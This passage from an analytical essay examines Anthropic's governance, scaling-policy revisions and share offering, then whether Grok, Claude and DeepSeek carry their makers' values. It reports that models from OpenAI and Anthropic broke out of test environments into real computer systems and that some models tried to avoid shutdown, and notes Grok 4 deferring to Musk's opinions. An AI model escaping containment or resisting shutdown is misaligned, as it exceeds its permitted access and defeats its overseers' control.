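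In November 2023, Amodei had a chance to show that he didn't need to win. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and offered Amodei either the chief executive's job or a merger of the two companies, and he turned down both. Dubach reads this sacrifice as a sign of sincerity. It does suggest that Amodei wasn't simply after the most powerful job in AI, but refusing also let him keep control of his own company. He also passed up a merger between rivals, one of the remedies that follow from the race model, though it might have collapsed within days because OpenAI's employees were in revolt. Even so, the refusal is weaker evidence that he put safety first than it seems.

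### The promise to pause

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it planned to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond certain capabilities only if it met safety standards. It published them that September as the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Models capable of more serious harm required stricter safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

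Anthropic's policy is also the best test of the race to the top. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both share the basic design of Anthropic's policy, in which a company tests for dangerous capabilities and commits to stronger safeguards at each threshold. Both also came after Anthropic's policy, which fits the claim that rivals copied it. But the research group now called METR was promoting the same kind of policy in 2023, and the British government asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its summit that November. Anthropic probably made it easier to ask others for such a policy by showing that a frontier company could operate under one. It's much less clear that the others would have published nothing without it.

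Rivals could also copy ways out of their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now stop for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

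A company with a large lead can pause and still be ahead, so this version of the promise applies when it is easiest to keep. If two companies are level, each can cite the other as a reason to continue, and that is when the race model predicts the most danger. OpenAI's Charter has a similar weakness, because its promise to help a rival applies clearly only after OpenAI has fallen well behind.

The best defence of the change is that pausing alone might not make anyone safer. If Anthropic stopped for six months and a careless company took its place, the world would get the same AI from worse people, and Anthropic would lose its influence. That may be right, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, because OpenAI and Google were already level with it or ahead. The promise was valuable because it applied even in that situation.

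Anthropic still interrupts its work after something goes wrong. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were pausing some evaluations when they disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. Pausing some tests for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than not training a new model while a competitor finishes one.

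Amodei went further in November, when he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe and under human control. He added that the company wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. Three weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's prospectus that it would unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but saw slowing down as something for the whole industry to do together. The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks he can be confident in his systems without falling behind. He didn't say what the company would do if he was wrong.

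### The refusal to the Pentagon

In the same month that Anthropic gave up the promise to pause alone, it refused a demand from the Defense Department, one of its most powerful customers, to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a designation associated with foreign adversaries. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company went to court.

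By refusing, Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million and, more seriously, its sales to other businesses that work for the military. Its total revenue shows no sign of the damage. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, including $11.56 billion in the second quarter. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the three months after the dispute, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter. It might have grown faster without the dispute. Anthropic couldn't have known in February how little it would suffer, so the refusal is good evidence that its leaders will risk a serious loss over how a customer uses Claude.

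Anthropic's dispute over the uses of its system was about control and values, while a pause is about safety, so the dispute isn't evidence that the company will slow down. Within weeks, Anthropic stood firm on those uses and loosened its commitment on the speed of development. A company racing to shape AGI would have reason to do both. It would lose a customer rather than its say in what the technology does, and it would keep developing because falling behind would also mean losing that say.

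Some critics think the company had conceded too much before the dispute began. One of them, kouteiheika, responds to the "calculated bet" passage by asking what is safe about helping the Defense Department and Palantir, a military software company, to kill people. Anthropic's limits did allow it to sell Claude for a good deal of military work. Its leaders think democracies need powerful AI to resist authoritarian states, so they see the sales as serving the purpose of the race. Someone who doesn't share that view can reasonably doubt that Anthropic is the careful developer the argument requires.

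### Ownership and control after the share offering

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The first trade, at $111.50, valued the company at around $2 trillion.

Anthropic's offering does not cap what investors can earn. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls its governance structure "novel", and most of what is new concerns who votes. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in a section on risks to investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that purpose.

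Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that benefit-corporation status legally allowed the company's board to consider wider harms, for instance when deciding whether to release a system, but that this wasn't enough for the problems the company foresaw. The law permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public.

Anthropic therefore created the trust, which has five seats for people with no financial stake in the company. It elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. It can't dismiss the chief executive, though a board majority it had chosen presumably could. On paper, this is a limit on control. The trustees also have no financial reason to hurry, but like the OpenAI directors who held no stake, they might still hurry out of fear of a rival.

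The trust hasn't always had its majority. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reports that in early October one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' three included Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Amodei had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat, so the vacancy shows only that it wasn't using all its power.

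The founders' special share carries a narrow majority of votes, which lets them choose the three directors whom the trust doesn't. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express, so four people can presumably outvote all other shareholders combined. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears without compensation. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly.

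Critics doubted the trust's power well before the listing. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't shown it could do anything shareholders disliked. The agreement governing the trust was still private in October 2026. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. At OpenAI in 2023, staff reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees now hold a special class of shares that carry votes only on certain matters, which gives them a lawful way to help do something similar. Many now own shares that would fall in value if the trust ordered a long pause.

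The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Financial Express lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of them, including some options. At the offer price, that is about $20 billion each, so a founder who keeps a fifth would have roughly $4 billion. The pledge limits their personal profit, but it reduces their motive to make money less than it appears to, because a founder who wants to spend the other $16 billion on curing diseases has as much reason to want it as one who would spend it on luxuries. According to Kahawatungu, 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Like the pledge, this sends some of the profits to good causes without changing who controls the company.

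Together, these rules protect Anthropic from investors who might rush out an unsafe system for money, and they do so much better than OpenAI's early structure protected OpenAI. They protect it less well from its founders, who have more votes than anyone else. That is a weakness if the main danger is a small group who sincerely believe that only they can be trusted with AGI.

It also can't protect the company from its bills. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering, so it isn't about to run out of money. But its third-quarter revenue was about $17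 billion, and the commitments equal roughly 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can meet them only if it grows a great deal, which probably means selling models as good as anyone's, and it faces that pressure however its investors vote.

### Coxon's resignation and the reply from inside

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He resigned on 8 September that year. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

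Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. In the full thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote of his two employers that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but were racing to build such AI first anyway, because they believed nobody else would behave responsibly. He called it arrogant for a private company to start such a gamble, and said that anyone attempting it should need extraordinary confidence that no better path existed.

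If he is right, many at Anthropic have adopted the full argument for building AGI first, including its underlying distrust of everyone else. His evidence is limited, since he had been there for less than a year and is describing his colleagues' motives. But his account fits the change in Anthropic's public wording, and a senior colleague supported part of it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, replied that Coxon was right that people there believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but admitted that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and no clear prospect of one.

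By the standard Anthropic set in 2023, his admission matters even if he is only partly right. Anthropic had said it would act as though safety might be unsolvable until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, and the person in charge of the research reported that the company had no plan. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, which was a kind of alarm. The prospectus is less clearly an alarm. Its roughly 94 pages of risks include a catastrophe too large for Anthropic to insure against and models that had tried to avoid being shut down. But Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger, mentioning the risk to humanity only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. If Anthropic believed it might have to help halt AI progress, it had good reason to tell its new shareholders so more plainly.

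In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith defended his decision to leave a charitable funder in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He thought advanced AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thought the benefits alone didn't justify the danger, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might do it anyway.

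Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought it did more good than harm. A frontier company can develop good tests for danger, share credible evidence of it and support suitable regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do so. He weighed this against the company's part in speeding up the race, and felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic. But he was less sure than he would have liked, and he argued that a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall. He wanted researchers to work on making AI safe as well as on restraining its development, since a pause is most useful if people use the time to solve safety problems.

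Carlsmith was about to take a paid job at Anthropic when he assessed it, and he acknowledged that money and colleagues might distort his views. He still wrote that there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely. He wished he were more confident that it would. Three months after he joined, Anthropic removed its clearest written promise that it might stop on its own.

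Carlsmith and Coxon disagree less than their opposite decisions suggest. Both want an enforceable way to stop everyone from building superintelligence before people know how to do it safely. Coxon thinks the recent hacking incidents have made agreements between American companies more practical, and that researchers should use this opportunity to demand different conditions. Carlsmith thinks some people should work inside a company while no agreement exists. According to MPR News, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, which suggests that leaving can also be an effective way to warn people, at least for a former insider.

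### Whether to trust the company at all

Other critics in the AI safety community think Anthropic's record is bad enough that its good intentions should no longer count for much. They point to its assurances about the frontier, its repeated weakening of its scaling policy and a trust whose terms are secret. They also accuse the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills in California and New York while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation. They argue that employees should decide in advance what evidence would make them leave, because leaders who believe in their mission will always find a strong argument for dropping the next promise.

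Anthropic can fairly answer some of these points. It endorsed California's later safety law, SB 53, in 2025, and it showed by refusing the Pentagon that it doesn't abandon every commitment under pressure. Critics can reply that it kept the commitment that preserved its own authority and dropped the one that would have slowed it down. Carlsmith, who trusts the company more than the critics do, still thought he might have pushed harder for regulation. The warning about leaders' arguments is also hard to dismiss, since each change at Anthropic has come with a reasonable explanation and nearly every one has left the company freer to compete.

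A simpler view is that outsiders should treat Anthropic as an ordinary company seeking profit. According to Mowshowitz, its main business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A normal technology company would have much the same plan. Anthropic's plan also resembles the race that Coxon resigned to avoid.

But ordinary companies don't let people with no stake in their profits elect most of their directors, and few would have risked angering the Defense Department over uses it considered lawful. The profit-seeking view may also be too reassuring. A company that wants only money will slow down if offered enough, and fines or taxes can change its behaviour. One that believes humanity's future depends on its staying ahead may pay the fine and continue. Legislators are probably safest assuming that Anthropic has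 both motives, and that a rule relying only on concern for safety, or only on the desire for money, will miss part of what drives it.

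## Whether Grok, Claude and DeepSeek carry their makers' values

Staying ahead helps a developer shape the future only if the developer also decides what its systems value. Today's chatbots allow a first test of this, because their makers want different things from them and outsiders have measured the results, though those results can't establish what would happen with AGI. Musk, for example, founded xAI in 2023 partly because he disliked the values he saw in ChatGPT.

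### Musk's alternative to ChatGPT

In April 2023 Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he planned a rival called TruthGPT. He worried that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" (Fortune, 2023). He had left OpenAI after the 2017 quarrel over who would control AGI, and now he also objected to its system's values. That July he announced a company whose mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*).

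Musk wanted his AI to be curious and truthful instead of giving it a fixed morality. According to CMSWire, he argued at the launch that programming a morality into an AI makes that morality easy to invert, just as creating the video-game hero Luigi risks creating his evil double, Waluigi. He also thought it dangerous to train an AI to say things it doesn't think are true, citing HAL 9000, the film computer that goes wrong after people tell it to lie. He thought a curious AI would spare humanity because humanity is more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system.

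Musk may be right about inversion, since a system that can recognise good conduct can presumably also recognise its opposite. But curiosity and honesty are values too, so he was still choosing a morality for his system, though a very short one that leaves out concern for people's welfare. An AI's curiosity about people may not protect them, since biologists find mice interesting and still sometimes harm them in experiments.

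### What xAI changed in Grok

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on Musk's social network, X. The best-documented changes to it are in its system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation. Rewriting a prompt takes minutes and leaves the trained model underneath as it was.

In February 2025 users found an instruction that kept Grok from using sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He told users that the company had reverted the change at once and that Musk "was not involved at any point", according to Fortune (2025). Outsiders have only his word that Musk was not involved. Users could find the instruction because xAI lets people read its prompts, which is to the company's credit.

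That July, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Musk also intervened personally, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his long-standing worries.

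The *New York Times* tried to measure the overall effect by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But FlowingData (2025) notes that about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. Musk was publicly complaining that Grok was too "woke", so he can't have wanted those shifts to the left. The test used few questions, and because it reused old prompts, it mainly measured their effect and could have missed changes in training.

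xAI also did not want everything that came with Grok's shift to the right. According to The Decoder, an instruction to be "politically incorrect" helped push Grok's answers to the right, but Musk's interventions sometimes led to extreme or offensive statements that the company later withdrew. In July 2025 Grok posted praise for Adolf Hitler. xAI had presumably wanted a chatbot that was less deferential to journalists. When an instruction is short, the model fills in the rest of the character from its training text, and some of the people in that text who boast of being politically incorrect also admire Hitler.

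Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes looked up its owner's opinions. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* reports that when the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Its visible reasoning included a note that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence". Two other people saw similar searches. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier positions and answered "Palestine".

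xAI apparently removed the behaviour by revising the prompt, according to AINews' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*. A version of the prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) includes the line "Trust your own knowledge and values", and permits Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Nobody outside xAI knows why the searches began. The model may simply have connected the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. If so, it had picked up a habit of deferring to the owner, and a new owner with different opinions would have inherited that deference.

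These episodes show that Musk has a great deal of control over Grok but has had less success giving it the values he wants. He owned the company, so he could change an answer overnight. He had to change it because two years of building an alternative to ChatGPT had produced a system whose first answer he disliked. The next owner can remove a value installed this way just as quickly.

### Grokipedia and its owner's politics

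In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its model writes. Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes Grokipedia as a supposedly more neutral alternative. Grokipedia is a useful test because a company's values might show more clearly in a million articles than in one awkward exchange.

*What did Elon change?* (2025), an early comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia, found that Grokipedia's entries on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament tended to cite more low-quality sources. Its entry on Keir Starmer repeated criticisms of his record as Britain's chief prosecutor, including one that Musk had made. The paper presents such passages as anecdotes, and anyone could find equally striking passages in a large encyclopedia to support another view.

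Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. They used a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a sentence's author is to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, the classifier scored 89% of Republican biographies as further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Democratic biographies scored about the same on both, on average.

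That no longer looks like favouritism once one takes account of each politician's voting record. Among the 1,022 politicians with a record in Congress, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author appears on both sites, but the increase is about twice as steep on Grokipedia. The biographies of the most liberal Democrats therefore move left there, while those of the most conservative Republicans move right. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

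They also checked whether Grokipedia helps Musk's allies. His political organisation, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 on each of 27 of the Republicans' races. Those 27 Republicans' biographies shifted right by 0.172 on average, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison is small and could miss mild favouritism, but it would probably have detected strong favouritism.

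Musk's politics may still have influenced Grokipedia. In the statistical fit, a politician at the exact political centre gets a biography that leans 0.067 further right on Grokipedia, about half the average shift for Republicans. The classifier also can't reliably distinguish a writer who shares a politician's views from one who describes them at length. Even so, Grokipedia makes left-wing Democrats sound more left-wing and describes them as their supporters would, which is odd given that Musk set out to remove left-wing bias.

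### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote down

Anthropic and OpenAI write down much more of what they want. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says Claude should give weight to its own instructions and to those of the businesses that build products on Claude and the people who use those products. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though a business can't turn Claude against its own users. Anthropic also says its interests should get no special weight when Claude informs or advises people.

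Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by considering whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and the people involved are acting openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Anthropic forbids absolutely.

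In the 2017 dispute, Sutskever and Brockman worried that a future AGI company would no longer depend on staff who could threaten to leave. A system that refuses to help with a coup would restore some of that check on the company's leaders. But the same constitution asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, in which case Claude should stop helping and become passive. Leaders who were refused could therefore train a version that didn't refuse, or use a specialised model, since the constitution covers only the company's mainstream ones. That would take time and the cooperation of engineers who might object or tell others, so the refusal would offer some protection, though not for long against people who controlled the training.

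Anthropic accepts this weakness because its training is imperfect. A Claude that wrongly believed Anthropic was staging a coup would be dangerous if it resisted correction, and Anthropic can't easily build a model that resists only when resistance is justified.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on a chain of command. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from the businesses that use its models, then those from individual users, and each level can decide what the one above leaves open. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI wrote that a model should have no further objectives of its own, such as earning revenue for OpenAI or avoiding shutdown. It also wrote that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and promised not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

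OpenAI's promise is about what OpenAI will allow, whereas Anthropic tells its system to refuse Anthropic. For someone worried about who wins the race, a good outcome depends mostly on who is at the top of the chain of command under OpenAI's approach, and more on whether training has worked under Anthropic's. Both companies have sought some public input into documents like these, but each decides the final text itself.

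### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

DeepSeek's models are a less clear case of a maker's values, because the strictest limits on what they can say come from the Chinese government. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, describes the country's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. Article 21 adds penalties under existing laws.

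The Chinese government has AI companies censor their own models and then checks their work. Its internet regulator has audited models, focusing heavily on how they answer politically sensitive questions, and during a 2025 campaign it publicly described how companies had tightened their filters. A DeepSeek executive who privately admired the Tiananmen protesters would still have to release a model that avoids the subject.

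Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, while the American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

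The gap between Chinese and American models was smaller on less sensitive topics, so weak technology can't explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, a Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused about 10% of the time, far less often than the later Chinese models. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that the rules caused the difference, and a single early model is weak evidence about timing. But regulation is the most likely explanation, because the government states what it requires and inspects for it, and researchers then find the required behavior in the models.

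The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency NIST, has also tested how often DeepSeek's models and others agree with misleading talking points of the Chinese Communist Party. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models agreed with 2% to 3%. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a later test with more questions, in which an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI each agreed with about 26% in Chinese. Moonshot's model agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

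CAISI is not neutral. The commerce secretary announced its first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and the test covered only Chinese propaganda, so it couldn't have found American propaganda. The results still fit the academic studies, and even by CAISI's count DeepSeek V3.1 went along with very few of the talking points in English. For DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro, CAISI published results on capability and cost but none on political content (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*).

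DeepSeek's models have also changed between versions. According to the China Media Project, a research group, earlier versions of R1 at least tried to match the depth of ChatGPT's answers on sensitive questions, while R1-0528 often produced political slogans. In October 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions. Other recent Chinese models seldom refused but often endorsed official positions, though some openly criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited UN documentation.

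If state values were hard to remove, a Chinese victory in the race might spread them to everyone who built on a Chinese model. Evidence conflicts on how hard they are to remove. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that the new model acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which DeepSeek's model had denied. CTGT's business is building customised models, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* cites a China Media Project investigation that found developers struggling to remove the official guidance. Ozerov's results fall in between, with some modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models leaning less towards Beijing, though the original lean could still return.

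### How far apart the makers are

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early comparison in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. Asking a model for its opinions directly often gives unstable answers. This method avoids that problem, but it relies on each model to interpret its own descriptions.

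As might be expected, American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and inclusion, and Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

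These findings support the paper's title, but Buyl and colleagues also found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were ideologically close to Grok, even though Musk had set up xAI as an answer to OpenAI's politics. Either the leaders of the three companies share an ideology, which seems unlikely, or something other than a founder's opinions was shaping the models. Buyl and colleagues tested an early version of Grok, from before the changes of 2025, and did not try to identify causes.

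In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) separated the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the prompt's language. They had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports and other texts about 60 political issues. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives the share of texts that were entirely positive on issues concerning China.

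| Model | Prompt in English | Prompt in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% |

OpenAI's model was about twice as likely to write something wholly favourable to China when prompted in Chinese as DeepSeek's was when prompted in English. Across all 60 issues, positions differed slightly more between prompt languages than between the models' countries of origin (averages of 0.0663 and 0.0559, where 0 means no difference). All four models most often wrote something neutral in both languages.

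Pan and Xu, by contrast, found that a model's origin mattered more than the language. They mostly counted refusals and false answers to questions the Chinese government wants to suppress, where a company has to block something on purpose. Lim and Röttger measured the slant of ordinary writing on a broader range of subjects, and that slant probably comes more from the text a model learned from. Makers seem to influence their models most on the few subjects that they, or their governments, have singled out.

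Training text also carries the values of people who don't build AI. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found signs of Chinese state-coordinated media in the training of American models. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from that material, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%, and Beijing did not have to compete in building AI for this to happen.

Models from different developers differ more consistently in how they treat people than in their politics. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers by asking them to fill in blanks in short scenarios. On 14 kinds of bad response, such as flattery and false balance, the developers tended to rank in the same order, with Anthropic's models doing best on average and Meta's worst. On questions with no correct answer, such as attitudes to economic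 inequality, the ranking followed no consistent pattern, and no two developers differed meaningfully on Trump's presidency. Models from the same developer also differed from each other about as much as the developers did. One small, old model accounts for much of Meta's poor result. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, who used AI models to write and screen the questions.

The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) found that pairs of models from different developers gave the same answer to 72.2% of its questions about value-laden choices, while pairs from the same developer agreed on 76.8%. After adjustment for each model appearing in many pairs, sharing a developer added only 3.6 percentage points of agreement, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 6.8.

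*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found larger differences when it tested models on situations in which worthwhile principles conflict. Models from the same company tended to express related values, but the values expressed by Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were hardly correlated. This is compatible with the 3.6-point average, since two people who agree on almost everything may still disagree when they have to choose between honesty and loyalty. For AGI, the hard cases are probably the ones to worry about, and the average could hide important disagreements there.

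### What systems do when they work alone

Nearly all these studies measure how models answer questions. A company that wants to shape the future needs to know what a system will do on a long task when nobody is watching, and the opinions in its answers may not reliably predict that.

Models' answers also vary with how the models are used. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, which lets a model carry out tasks by itself, refusals and pro-China answers typically became less frequent. Forcing models to answer yes or no also changed the results, and more of them began to reason about what answer was expected. But some models used official Chinese terminology about Taiwan in routine work that nobody had framed as political. OpenAI's newest image model did this, and it is hard to imagine that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

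The main experiment in the *Deep Value Benchmark* suggests one reason a maker's values might not carry over. It showed models a person's choices in which a value always appeared together with a superficial feature. For example, the person might always prefer the option that avoided harm, and that option was always in formal language. The benchmark then separated the two and asked what the person would choose. The models followed the value only about 30% of the time, less often than chance. They were learning from examples in a conversation, and training may work better. But developers also train values largely by example, so a system could make the same mistake in training.

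In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other people's computers. The companies have different founders and different documents about what their systems should value, but neither wanted its models to do this. Anthropic also asks Claude to accept being shut down, which some models had tried to avoid. If Amodei is right to blame mistakes in training, the makers produced this behaviour through their training, but it didn't reflect their values.

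These incidents don't show that the models had a stable plan of their own. The companies noticed them and began working on the causes, and a more careful developer may well be better at finding such mistakes before they do harm. That is a reason to prefer a developer for its engineering and patience, but most of Musk, Altman and Amodei's complaints about one another are about other things.

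## The United States and China as a contest over values

In 2015 Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and by 2024 he was making much the same argument about countries. He published an article in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024 about who would control AI, which Ma (2024) quotes at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*. Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead or nations and movements "that don't share our values" would use AI to expand their power, and he saw "no third option".

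The argument becomes more dangerous when the rivals are countries. Congress can impose the same rules on every American company, but no legislature can impose them on both the American and Chinese governments. Countries also have armies, so one that is falling behind can attack the one ahead instead of working faster.

### What the American statements ask for

Altman called for tighter security to protect the lead, far more data centres and power plants, a policy on exports and foreign investment, and new ways for the world to set norms for AI. He mainly feared a rival's power, and cited values as the reason it mattered who held that power. He wrote that authoritarian governments with the lead could develop new cyberweapons and force companies to hand over users' data. He also complained to Axios (2024) that politicians were not taking the matter seriously enough.

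Altman had himself proposed a third option, which was to regulate superintelligence through an international agency. Rendall and colleagues list a statement he published with Brockman and Sutskever in May 2023 among the proposals for such an agency. In his 2024 article he still asked for global norms, a trace of that idea, but he mostly asked governments to help the American side stay ahead. OpenAI needed more data centres in any case, so the article is weak evidence of what he feared most.

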